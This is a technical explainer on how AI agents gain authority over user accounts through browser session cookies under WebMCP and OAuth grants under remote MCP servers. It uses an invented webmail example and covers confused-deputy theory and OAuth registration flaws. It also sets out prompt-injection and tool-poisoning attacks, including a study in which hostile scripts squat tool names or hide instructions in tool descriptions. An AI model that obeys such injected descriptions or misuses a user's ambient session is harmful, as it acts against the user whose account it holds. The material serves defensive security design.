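# Logged-in browser sessions and OAuth grants as sources of authority for AI agents that call website tools

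## Cookies, tokens and two ways for an agent to call a site

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for a user, either by calling tools (functions that other software offers to it) or by operating web pages as a person would. Many of the tasks people want done involve accounts that require a login, such as mail, shopping or banking, so the agent needs authority that the website will accept. It can work inside a browser where the user has already logged in, and the site then treats its requests as the user's own. Alternatively, the user can give the agent's software a separate permission, which the software presents to a server that the site runs for programs. A draft browser feature called WebMCP builds on the first method, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) commonly uses the second.

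### The session cookie

Browsers and web servers communicate over HTTP, which handles each request independently. HTTP itself does not link a request for an inbox to the password typed a minute earlier, so sites use cookies to make that link. When a user logs in, the server typically creates a record of the login and sends the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that points to that record. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the same site, and the server looks up the record and treats those requests as the user's. This state, called a logged-in session, lasts until the user logs out or the server lets the record expire.

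The browser attaches the cookie automatically so that users don't have to enter a password at every click. But the cookie identifies only the session, not what triggered a request, which could be a click, a script in the page or a program driving the browser. Some sites therefore add their own checks, such as asking for the password again before a dangerous operation.

### What OAuth replaced

In the 2000s, a service that offered to import a user's contacts would often ask for the password to the user's email account. The service then had access to everything the password opened. The user could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

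OAuth, first published in 2007, lets a user authorize a program without giving it their password. An authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens. The result is an OAuth grant, a recorded permission for a named client program to use part of the user's account. The client receives an access token, usually short-lived, which it sends with each request. It may also receive a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

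An access token's scopes are named permissions, such as permission to read mail but not send it. Its audience is the one server that should accept it, the server for which the authorization server issued it. If an operation requires a scope that the token lacks, the client can ask the user for more permissions, a procedure called step-up authorization. MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 and later security advice in one document.

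### MCP and WebMCP

MCP is a common format in which an agent's software can list and call a server's tools. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP turned two in the last week of November 2026 and that more than 2,500 people have contributed to it. An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. This discussion concerns remote servers, which the software reaches over HTTP and which may require an access token. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties that a call to a remote server can involve, which are the user, the host (the application the user sees), one or more clients inside it, the servers, their authorization servers, and any databases or services behind them.

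WebMCP puts the tools in the web page instead. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, defines tools as JavaScript functions with plain-language descriptions and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of each function's inputs. An in-page tool is a function that a page registers in this way, and it runs in the page with the user's session. The draft compares such a page to an MCP server whose tools are in the browser. The tools have a similar form, but permissions work differently because WebMCP has no authorization server and issues no token of its own.

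Without WebMCP, a browser agent has to work out from screenshots or page code what each button does, and imitate a person's clicks and typing. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* calls this actuation and argues that declared tools are more reliable because the agent has fewer steps to interpret. An unofficial guide, also titled *WebMCP*, makes another argument for WebMCP, that a separate server forces developers to duplicate the user's state and login, which the page already has.

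A site can attach tool hints to both kinds of tool. These labels describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data, but nothing ensures they are accurate.

One route may not displace the other. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) is a discussion paper for the autumn meetings of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Le Hegaret recalls that a year earlier the common expectation was that agents would bypass the browser and use programming interfaces and MCP servers, but now thinks MCP is unlikely ever to offer as many endpoints as there are websites. Le Hegaret argues that service providers still rely on websites because the browser already handles authentication, keeps sites isolated from one another, and lets a human step in.

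### Where the two specifications stand

WebMCP is still a draft. Authors from Microsoft and Google published the first explainer on 13 August 2025, according to a Korean-language introduction, *WebMCP, Web 문서를 읽는 AI 에이전트에게 사용 가능한 기능을 도구로 알려주는 웹* (2026). A W3C Community Group, a forum for early ideas, now develops the draft, which carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track. The interface has also changed while people were trying to use it. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, notes that the group cut two functions in March 2026, replaced a third some weeks later, and then moved the whole interface from one browser object to another.

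Even so, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products in August 2026, according to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026). On 5 November the unofficial guide listed support in ChatGPT's desktop app, which has a built-in browser, experimental support in the Brave browser, and origin trials in Chrome and Edge. In an origin trial, a site registers to use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors for a limited time. Firefox and Safari had not settled on a position.

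W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviews of WebMCP were all still open on 20 August, according to *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a W3C group call. Dominic Farolino, who has led much of the drafting, said on the call that security was one of the biggest sticking points, partly because people confused WebMCP with other features. He said the group was working to make clear that WebMCP and MCP face different threats. The group planned to meet in Dublin on 27 October. The draft was still not a standard on 2 December, when Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) described an experimental interface whose design might change, available for testing in Edge 159 or later.

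MCP is much further along. Its maintainers name each revision by date, and as of early December 2026 the current one is 2026-07-28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release and reports over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits. The revision tightened authorization in six places, though Tabata stresses that none of the six is a new idea and that earlier revisions already used OAuth 2.1 as their foundation. Agent identity is among the priorities in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026), and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, November 2026) announced a plan for two releases a year.

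### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security researchers had a vocabulary for the difference between a cookie and a token long before anyone built agents. That vocabulary starts with *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write debugging output over the billing records.

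Hardy argues that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the one file name would not have been enough either, because that file's directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The trouble was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write to the file.

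*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) generalizes the story. It defines a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority. The paper calls the condition that makes this so easy "ambient authority", which it defines as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". (Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble.) The paper compares ambient authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions work like this. A program asks to open a file without presenting any credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user the program runs as.

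Purpose links the two ideas, because a program that cannot identify which authority it is using cannot reserve each one for its intended job. With separate keys, the compiler could have used one for billing and another for the user's output.

A session cookie closely fits the definition of ambient authority. When a page requests an operation, the browser adds the cookie automatically, without anyone choosing to use it. This makes possible a confused deputy attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page causes the visitor's browser to send a request to another site, the browser attaches that site's cookie, and the site carries out the request. Browsers and sites now defend against this by checking where a request came from. These checks do not help much when the request comes from the right page but the program that prompted it has been misled.

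An access token is more like a key, since the client has to select and present it. Miller and colleagues warn, however, that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but does not prevent it. Someone who tries every key on the ring at a door is still at risk. The warning applies to OAuth because an agent's software normally chooses a token according to the server it is calling, and the language model need not handle the token. If one token covers both reading and sending mail, the software will present it to send a message whether the user wanted the message sent or a stranger's text led the model to send it.

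Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't reliably keep the two apart. Le Hegaret compares the danger to older attacks in which an intruder inserted a script into a page, except that ordinary words in a page, a document or a tool's response can now be enough. The harm depends on how the agent handles untrusted text and on how much authority it holds, which may be a lot for a browser agent. Huang (2025), in a set of Microsoft slides titled *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, assumes that an agent can inherit the user's identity from the browser.

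### Alice's webmail

In the invented example used throughout this comparison, Alice has a webmail account that allows six operations. The webmail service offers agents the same three tools by two routes, as in-page tools on its website and on a remote server.

| Operation | Tool for agents | Extra check by the site |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | search | none |
| Write a draft | draft | none |
| Send a message | send | none |
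| Delete a message | none | none |
| Set forwarding to another address | none | none |
| Close the account | none | Alice's password again |

Alice might ask her agent to find the plumber's last message and draft a reply. This task needs two of the three tools and two of the six operations. The website still has ordinary buttons for the other operations, and according to Microsoft's documentation, WebMCP does not prevent an agent from using a site's other controls. On the remote server, the agent finds only the three tools, and what its token allows depends on the scopes that the service defined and Alice approved. On either route, the agent reads Alice's mail, which can come from anyone who knows her address.

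The comparison is about what happens to Alice in each case. Who asks for her permission, when, and does the request describe what the agent is about to do? Can she let the agent draft messages without letting it send them? If she changes her mind halfway through, how does she stop the agent, and does that also log her out? If she finds a message in her sent folder that she doesn't remember, can the service tell whether she or the agent sent it? And if a stranger's email misleads the agent, how many of the six operations can it carry out before something other than its own judgment stops it?

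## What happens when an agent calls a tool in a logged-in page

Suppose Alice is logged in to her webmail in an open browser tab, and she tells her agent to send a reply it has drafted. The agent calls the page's send tool, and the mail server sends the message from her account. The agent, browser, page and server each do part of this work, and each checks something different.

### The page registers the tool

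No agent can call the tool until the page has registered it. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document the syntax that Chrome used in October 2026. With that syntax, the webmail page could register its send tool like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "send",
  description: "Send an email from the signed-in user's account",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
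    properties: {
      to: { type: "string" },
      subject: { type: "string" },
      body: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["to", "body"]
  },
  execute: async (message) => {
    const response = await fetch("/api/send", {
      method: "POST",
      headers: { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
      body: JSON.stringify(message)
    });
    return response.ok ? "Sent" : "Not sent";
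  }
});
```

The name, description and schema are for the agent. The `execute` function is ordinary page code, and nothing in it deals with logging in.

Many older guides write `navigator.modelContext` instead of `document.modelContext`. A tool list belongs to one document (a single loaded page), but two documents can share a navigator object, so the browser had to swap lists internally. Dominic Farolino raised the problem in *Question*, a request for advice sent to W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, later removed the old name, according to a change copied into Mozilla's bug tracker.

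A site can also turn an HTML form into a tool by adding attributes, but developers seem to prefer JavaScript. Farolino reported in August that Chrome's origin trial had recorded about 172 million tool registrations through JavaScript and about 20,000 through forms. The figures appear in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of the group's WebMCP review.

The browser checks a registration before adding the tool to the list. The draft specification, *WebMCP*, requires the document to be active and to have permission to use the feature. The tool's name must be new to that page and no longer than 128 characters, its description can't be empty, and its schema must convert to JSON, a standard text format for data. The browser does not check that the description is true, so a page could describe a tool as saving a draft when it actually sends the message.

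### The agent calls it and the browser adds the cookie

The browser gives its built-in agent what the draft calls an observation, which contains the tool definitions and often screenshots. The agent does not run code in the page. The draft lets each browser choose the observation's format, but expects it to tell the agent which origin each tool came from. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to keep sites apart. An agent can also be a script inside a page, such as a shop's chat assistant. It fetches the list of tools with `getTools()` and calls a tool with `executeTool()`.

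Alice's agent picks the send tool and writes the arguments, which are the plumber's address, a subject and the text. The agent's software may check the call against her instructions or ask her to confirm it. The browser then passes the arguments to the page's function. The May 2026 version of the draft has no step that compares the arguments with the schema, so a careful site validates them itself.

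The function now does what the page's Send button would do. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents*, a developer guide, makes the same point about tools in general: the guide notes that the page still owns the implementation and can reuse its existing functions. In shortened form, the request that leaves the browser looks like this:

```http
POST /api/send HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
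Content-Type: application/json
Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin
Cookie: session=7f3a91

{"to":"plumber@example.com","subject":"Tuesday","body":"Ten is fine."}
```

The browser, not the page's function, added the cookie line and the `Sec-Fetch-Site` line. The `Sec-Fetch-Site` line marks the request as coming from the site's own page. Servers use it to reject cross-site request forgery, and here it is accurate because the webmail's own code sent the request. Some sites also require each request to include a secret value placed in the page, and the page's function can supply that too.

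The server looks up the session and finds that it belongs to Alice. It applies the same checks as it does to her other messages, such as a daily sending limit, and sends the email. Nothing in this request identifies the agent or the tool. The function returns "Sent", and the browser passes that result to the agent.

The agent supplied three pieces of text and received one word back, and it never held the cookie. Sites commonly mark a session cookie as HttpOnly, which stops even the page's own scripts from reading it. A misled agent then can't paste the cookie into a message for a stranger to use on another computer. But the agent can still act as Alice, because the browser will attach the cookie to any request the agent causes the page to make.

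This protection also depends on how the agent controls the browser. The model in Cloudflare's *Browser agent* writes code that can run any command in the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for debugging and automating Chrome. The protocol has commands for reading cookies, including HttpOnly ones. Such an agent could read Alice's session cookie unless something else stopped it.

### Where tools can exist, and for how long

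WebMCP works only in secure contexts, which for public websites means pages loaded over HTTPS. This prevents someone on the same café network from rewriting the page's tools as the page loads.

Chrome also requires origin isolation for WebMCP (Chrome for Developers, August 2026). An old browser feature, `document.domain`, lets pages on two subdomains agree to be treated as the same origin. Chrome disables WebMCP on any page that keeps this feature on, because the page's origin could change after the browser has recorded it as the tool's owner.

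Tools disappear with the document that registered them. If Alice closes the tab, the send tool is gone, and if she moves to another site, that site's page has to register its own tools. Many webmail sites, however, load one document and redraw it as the user moves around, so their tools stay until the page's code removes them with an AbortSignal, a standard JavaScript object for cancelling operations. According to Klepper and Beaufort, since Chrome 153 a page can remove a tool without interrupting a call in progress, so removing the send tool need not stop a message that is already being sent.

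### Frames from other sites

A page can embed a page from another site in a frame, and the two documents keep their separate origins. One of the two settings that govern tools in this case is a permissions policy named `tools`, which the outer page uses to control what its frames may do. By default, a page and its same-origin frames can register tools, but frames from other origins cannot. The outer page can lift this restriction for a frame by adding `allow="tools"` to it.

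The second setting, `exposedTo`, lists other origins whose pages may see and call a tool. Suppose a customer-records site embeds Alice's webmail in a frame so that its own chat assistant can use the webmail's send tool. The customer-records page must allow tools in the frame. The webmail must list the customer-records site in `exposedTo` when it registers the tool, and the assistant must name the webmail when it calls `getTools()`. If Alice's session works inside the frame, the customer-records site can then send mail as her.

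In its guidance on tool security, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to expose tools only to origins they trust to act for the user. Even a read-only tool can reveal private data. A conformance test listed in Mozilla's bug tracker requires that a page's tools be available only within that page and its frames, and not to a page in another window, even if one page opened the other.

`exposedTo` restricts which pages can see a tool, but it doesn't restrict the browser's own agent. The draft's procedure for building an observation collects tools from the main document and every frame below it without checking `exposedTo`. Under the draft's default, the agent can therefore see a framed site's tools, but the outer page cannot.

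The group that writes the draft argued over this default on 16 April 2026, according to the W3C minutes. Johann Hofmann worried that a hostile page could embed a bank site whose tools can make transactions, then use convincing text to get the agent to call one, without calling any tool itself. He wanted the default to hide framed tools from the agent as well. Farolino replied that an attacker who can trick the agent into calling a tool could also trick it into clicking the bank's buttons. Yoav Weiss suggested exposing tools to agents but not to other origins, and Chrome's documentation now describes roughly that arrangement.

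The permissions policy doesn't resolve Hofmann's worry, because the outer page controls it and a hostile page would allow tools in the frame. The bank has to protect itself by refusing to load inside other sites' pages or by registering no tools when it loads there.

### Scripts from elsewhere in the same page

Frames have their own origins, but a script that a page loads from an advertising or analytics company runs with the page's origin and has the same access to WebMCP. Origin checks therefore can't distinguish it from the site's own code. The group's issue 159, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context", is about this problem ("3P" means third-party). However, the April discussion under that heading turned to frames, and `exposedTo`, which the group decided to specify, does not restrict a script that shares the page's origin.

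In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what such a script could do to an agent. They built pages for four tasks: searching a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out of a shop and updating a graphics driver. A hostile script altered the tools while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on the task. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker's server. The averages across models and tasks were as follows.

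| What the hostile script did | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool's name before the page could | 100% | 17% |
| Removed the page's tool and took over its name | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool whose description told the agent to call it first | 59% | 81% |
| Hid that instruction in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |

The first attack is possible because the draft doesn't let a page register the same name twice, so whoever registers a name first keeps it. A better model would not obviously help, because the agent sees only the false tool under the expected name. Every model, including the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed every time on tasks where the real tool was missing for this reason. The success of attacks through descriptions depended much more on the model. Claude Opus never called the tool with the very long description in 40 runs,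 while Gemini called it in 72% of its runs.

The low completion rates in the first two rows might give Alice some warning, but Lee and colleagues attribute them to the crudeness of their own hostile tools. A better imitation could return a plausible result and let the task continue. In a separate timing test, replacing a tool always worked if the script finished before the agent started, and never worked after the agent had fetched its list of tools. This seems inconsistent with the 94% in the main experiment, where the replacement came during the task.

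A hostile script in Alice's webmail could already read her inbox and send mail as her, without any agent. With WebMCP, it can also ask the agent for information that isn't in the page. Huang assumes in the slides that an agent may have the user's browsing history and payment details and may carry context from one website to another. The script could offer a fake send tool with an argument for such details.

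Lee and colleagues also tried two defences. One refused to let a second origin take over a tool's name, and the other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. Together they cut successful attacks to zero, although the agent still called the target tool in most attempts. However, the researchers enforced the origins in software between the agent and the page, and they used a JavaScript imitation of WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version. A real browser gives the advertising script the same origin as the webmail, so the first defence would work there only if the browser recorded which script registered each tool, as the paper recommends.

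### Extensions

An agent can be part of a browser extension, a program that users install to add features to the browser. The draft counts both this kind of agent and one supplied by the browser maker as a browser's agent. Klepper and Beaufort point to a sample extension that finds and runs tools in a page and its frames, including frames from other origins.

An extension's access depends largely on the permissions the user gave it. An extension with access to every site can work in Alice's webmail even if the webmail registered no tools, and one with permission to read cookies may be able to read her session cookie. In April the Community Group that writes the draft was still discussing a dedicated interface for extensions to list and call tools. A member of the group that handles extension standards had also asked whether extensions should be able to offer their own tools to the browser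 or to websites.

### The buttons are still there

Most browser agents can click and type as well as call tools, so Alice's agent could still set up forwarding through the form on the settings page. The form's request carries the same cookie as the send tool's request, and the server accepts both. Leaving forwarding off the tool list only makes it slower for the agent to set up.

Agents mix tool calls and clicks in ordinary use. In the hotel-booking example from Cloudflare's guide, *WebMCP*, the agent searches with a tool, clicks a hotel on the page and then calls two more tools to book it.

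The tool list would limit an agent that could only call tools. Idan Levin, commenting on the TAG review, argued that a dedicated interface gives sites one clear place to control and monitor agents. That is true of agents confined to the interface, but each agent's developer decides whether to confine it, and WebMCP gives the webmail no way to require this.

Farolino told the TAG that this is the wrong layer for a solution, since no browser interface can stop an agent from reading someone's email and typing personal details into the wrong site. Agents already do this without WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG accepted the point but said a new web platform feature should improve on the current situation. In September another member, Marcos Caceres, said the permissioning layer was still missing and that the people working on WebMCP knew it. The TAG had not finished its review by 26 October.

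For now, agent developers are responsible for much of the work. Chrome's separate guidance for them (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends restricting interactions between origins and confirming actions with the user.

### When the browser runs on a provider's server

Alice's browser can also run in a data center instead of on her own computer. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) announces a service in which agents control Chrome on Cloudflare's network through the DevTools Protocol. A tool call follows the same steps there. The page registers the tool, the tool's function runs, and the browser attaches a cookie, but the remote browser has its own cookies.

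A new hosted browser isn't logged in to any of Alice's accounts, so an agent that opens her webmail in it gets the login page. The agent's software has a Cloudflare API token, but the token only authorizes the software to control the browser. The browser needs a separate webmail session, which it can get in several ways.

Alice can log in herself, so the automation script never needs her password. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes how a person takes over the live browser to type a password or complete a second login step, then hands control back. Once she has logged in, the webmail has a second session for her, separate from the one on her laptop, and the agent can return to it later. Cloudflare's *Browser* documents a browser that keeps its tabs, cookies and login between the agent's turns as long as the browser session stays open.

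The developer can instead supply the credential. For pages that require a login, Cloudflare's instructions show how to pass in a username and password or a session cookie. The developer's software then holds the credential, even if the credential never reaches the language model.

A third way is to copy the cookies from Alice's own browser. *Web agent authentication*, by the browser automation company Browser Use, explains that the hosted browser then has the same cookies, so each website treats the agent as the user. It describes copying the browser's whole cookie store. Unless Alice can choose which sites' cookies to copy, an agent that needs only her webmail could also get her bank and shopping sessions.

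In all three cases the webmail treats the session as Alice's, but the cookie is on a machine she doesn't control. Anyone who obtained the developer's API token might be able to connect to the running browser and use her account. Several programs can share one hosted browser, so the developer also has to keep customers apart. The example in Cloudflare's *Reuse sessions* gives each request a separate context with its own cookies and storage. If a developer put two customers in the same context, one customer's agent could act in the other's account. A developer can avoid using Alice's session by giving the agent its own account, if the webmail lets Alice share a mailbox with it.

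A hosted browser may also lack some of the limits that Chrome enforces. Cloudflare offers WebMCP in an experimental version of Chrome and in a second browser, Kitesurf. According to Cloudflare's documentation, Kitesurf neither implements the `tools` permissions policy nor filters tools by origin. Kitesurf also has no live view, so Alice could not step in to approve a pending tool call. The W3C group agreed in May to design a way for tools to reach a user outside the browser.

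Cloudflare's setup also uses both protocols. The agent connects to an MCP server called Chrome DevTools MCP, which gives it one tool for listing a page's WebMCP tools and another for running them. When the agent sends Alice's email this way, its commands travel over MCP, but the webmail still accepts the request because of her cookie. She has not approved any OAuth scopes for the webmail, and the agent has no access token for it.

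## What happens when an agent calls a remote server with an OAuth grant

Suppose Alice's agent sends the same reply to the plumber through the webmail service's remote MCP server. The agent is part of a desktop program, which OAuth calls the client. The client has never connected to this server, so it has no access token and must get one with Alice's approval. The first call takes more than a dozen messages among the client, the MCP server, the authorization server and Alice's browser. After that, each call takes one request and one response.

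Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so a server may accept calls from anyone. If a server reached over HTTP does support authorization, it should follow the steps below. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as a setting that contains an API key (a fixed secret that a service issues to a program).

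### The server refuses the first request

The client's first request has no token, so the server rejects it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.mail.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="mail:send"
```

The 401 status code means the request needs a valid credential. The header gives the address of a metadata file and the scope this call requires. The file lists one or more authorization servers that issue tokens for the MCP server. The client picks one, here `login.mail.example`, and downloads a second file from it that lists the addresses for requesting approval and tokens.

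So far the client has followed addresses from a server it has no particular reason to trust. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires it to check the second file. Every authorization server has an identifier, called an issuer, and the file must contain the same issuer that the client used to find the file. If a file on `attacker.example` names `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it. Otherwise a hostile authorization server could pose as another and defeat a later check that relies on the issuer.

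The addresses themselves can also be dangerous. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a hostile MCP server that lists an address inside a private network. A client running in a data center would fetch that address from behind the firewall and might reach a service that hands out cloud credentials. The guidance recommends that clients require HTTPS and refuse private addresses.

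### The client identifies itself

Before the authorization server can ask Alice for permission, it needs a client name to show her and a redirect address for sending the result. Developers traditionally register these details with each service in advance. The software engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), says this is difficult with agents because the MCP servers they will talk to aren't known beforehand.

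The Model Context Protocol (MCP) at first relied on dynamic client registration, in which a client sends its details to an open address on the authorization server and receives a client ID. According to Varda, practically nobody had implemented this before MCP. In an August 2025 blog post, MCP's maintainers described the problems it caused for operators. Each installation registered separately, so one person using the same program on two computers created two records, and an administrator might see thousands of records for a single program. Anyone could add records to the database, and the authorization server had no safe way to notify a client that its ID had expired.

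Dynamic registration also lets clients make up their own details. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this at a service that gives coding agents access to error reports. The attacker could register a client with a redirect address on their own site, then send a victim a link to the service's real approval page. If the victim approved, the attacker would receive a code to exchange for an access token. Of the 119 servers the researchers tested, 114 accepted any redirect address from an anonymous registrant.

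The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps it for older authorization servers and sets a minimum of twelve months before MCP removes a deprecated feature. New software should use a Client ID Metadata Document instead. The client's ID is an HTTPS address, where the developer publishes a file like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
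  "client_name": "Example Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the `client_id` in the file matches the file's address exactly, and to accept only the redirect addresses that the file lists. An attacker can publish a file with the same client name on another domain, but can't change the one on `agent.example`. The server doesn't need to store registration records, though it may keep a temporary copy of the file. Carleton and Parecki (2025) argue in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that a server can then use a client's domain to decide whether to trust it, even if the server has never dealt with that client before.

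They also acknowledge that their proposal does not prevent a malicious program from impersonating the real client. The redirect address in the example, `127.0.0.1`, is Alice's own computer, and another program there could listen at the same address. If that program began the process with the real client's ID, Alice would see the correct name when she approved. Dynamic registration has the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to display the host name of the redirect address and recommends an extra warning when a client's only redirect addresses are on the user's computer.

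When a client supports several registration methods, the Model Context Protocol recommends that it first use any existing registration with the server, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, it should ask the user to enter the client details.

### Alice approves in her browser

The client now opens Alice's browser at the authorization server's approval address. It adds these parameters, shown here without the encoding that web addresses need:

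```text
response_type=code
client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
scope=mail:send
state=4b81c2
code_challenge=qX3vT9...
code_challenge_method=S256
resource=https://mcp.mail.example/mcp
```

Alice has to be logged in for this step. If she is already logged in and the authorization server shares that login with the webmail site, her browser sends the session cookie and she goes straight to the consent screen. If not, she logs in first. The OAuth route therefore also begins with a logged-in session, but here the session is used only to show the authorization server that Alice is the person approving. The client does not receive her password or her cookie.

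When she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback?code=m7Rk2p
  &state=4b81c2&iss=https://login.mail.example
```

The code is a single-use value that the client can exchange for an access token. As one of several checks that protect the code, the authorization server must confirm that the redirect address in the request matches a registered address character for character before sending the code. This prevents an attacker from altering the link so that Alice's approval sends the code to the attacker's site.

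The client then compares `state` with the value it sent. Without this check, an attacker could get Alice's client to accept a code for the attacker's account. Her agent might then save her drafts in the attacker's mailbox.

The client also checks `iss`, the issuer, against the one it recorded during discovery. This protects against a mix-up attack, in which one of the client's authorization servers is hostile and tries to get the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. The July revision requires clients to check `iss` whenever it is present, but only recommends that authorization servers include it. If a response lacks `iss`, the client must reject it when the server's metadata indicates that `iss` will be included. Otherwise, the client goes ahead without this protection.

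### The client exchanges the code for a token

The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, without going through the browser:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.mail.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code&code=m7Rk2p
&client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
&code_verifier=u8Jw0e...&resource=https://mcp.mail.example/mcp
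```

The `code_verifier` is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Before opening the browser, the client generated a random secret, the verifier, and put only a hash of it in the approval address, as the `code_challenge`. Nobody can practically recover the verifier from the hash. The authorization server now hashes the verifier and compares the result with the earlier challenge. A program that intercepted the code on its way back to the client could not exchange it without the verifier. MCP clients must use PKCE and must stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support for it.

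PKCE does not help when the attacker starts the process, as in the attack on the error-reporting service, because the attacker can choose the verifier and put the matching challenge in the link. Only checks on the client's identity and redirect address, or Alice's suspicion, can stop that attack.

The `resource` parameter appears in both requests and names the MCP server where the client intends to use the token. Suppose Alice connects her agent to a hostile MCP server advertised as a receipt organizer. The server could list her webmail's authorization server in its metadata and request the `mail:send` scope. Alice would see a familiar login page, and if she approved, her client would send the resulting token to the hostile server. But because the client would have named the hostile server as the resource, the authorization server would set that server as the token's audience, if it issued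 a token at all, and the webmail's server would refuse the token.

This protection requires the authorization server to support the parameter, and some do not. MCP clients must send the parameter regardless. If the authorization server does not support it, the MCP server must find another way to verify that it was the intended recipient.

### The client makes the call

The client can now repeat the request that the server refused. In shortened form, and following an example in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, it looks like this:

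```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.mail.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbG...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"send","arguments":{
   "to":"plumber@example.com","subject":"Tuesday",
   "body":"Ten is fine."}}}
```

The third line contains the access token, which the client adds only to requests for this server. If a hostile web page made Alice's browser send a request to the same address, the browser would not add the token, so cross-site request forgery would fail. But "bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it, so a thief who copied it from the client's storage or a server log could make calls that look legitimate.

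The server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server. If any check fails, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but lacks the `mail:send` scope, the server should return a 403, which the client can answer with step-up authorization. Otherwise the server sends the email. The client must send the token with every request, and the server repeats these checks each time.

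The client no longer needs the browser, so it can still call the send tool after Alice closes the webmail tab and shuts the browser down. In-page tools, by contrast, disappear when the page closes. If her agent ran on a provider's server, it could answer the plumber while her laptop was off. With a refresh token, the client can keep working after its first access token expires.

### The credential behind the server

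The access token lets the agent's client use the MCP server, but that server may need another credential to reach Alice's mail. If the webmail service runs the MCP server itself, it can handle this internally. If a different company runs it, Alice also approves a grant that lets that company's server use her webmail account. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they studied. In their example, an MCP server for the note-taking service Notion accepts one token from the agent's client and uses another for Notion's API.

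MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the MCP server forwards the client's token to the service behind it. A server that did this without checking that the token was issued for it could accept a stolen token, and the thief could use the server to extract data. Passthrough may also prevent the MCP server from telling its clients apart and cause the service behind it to log requests under the wrong identity.

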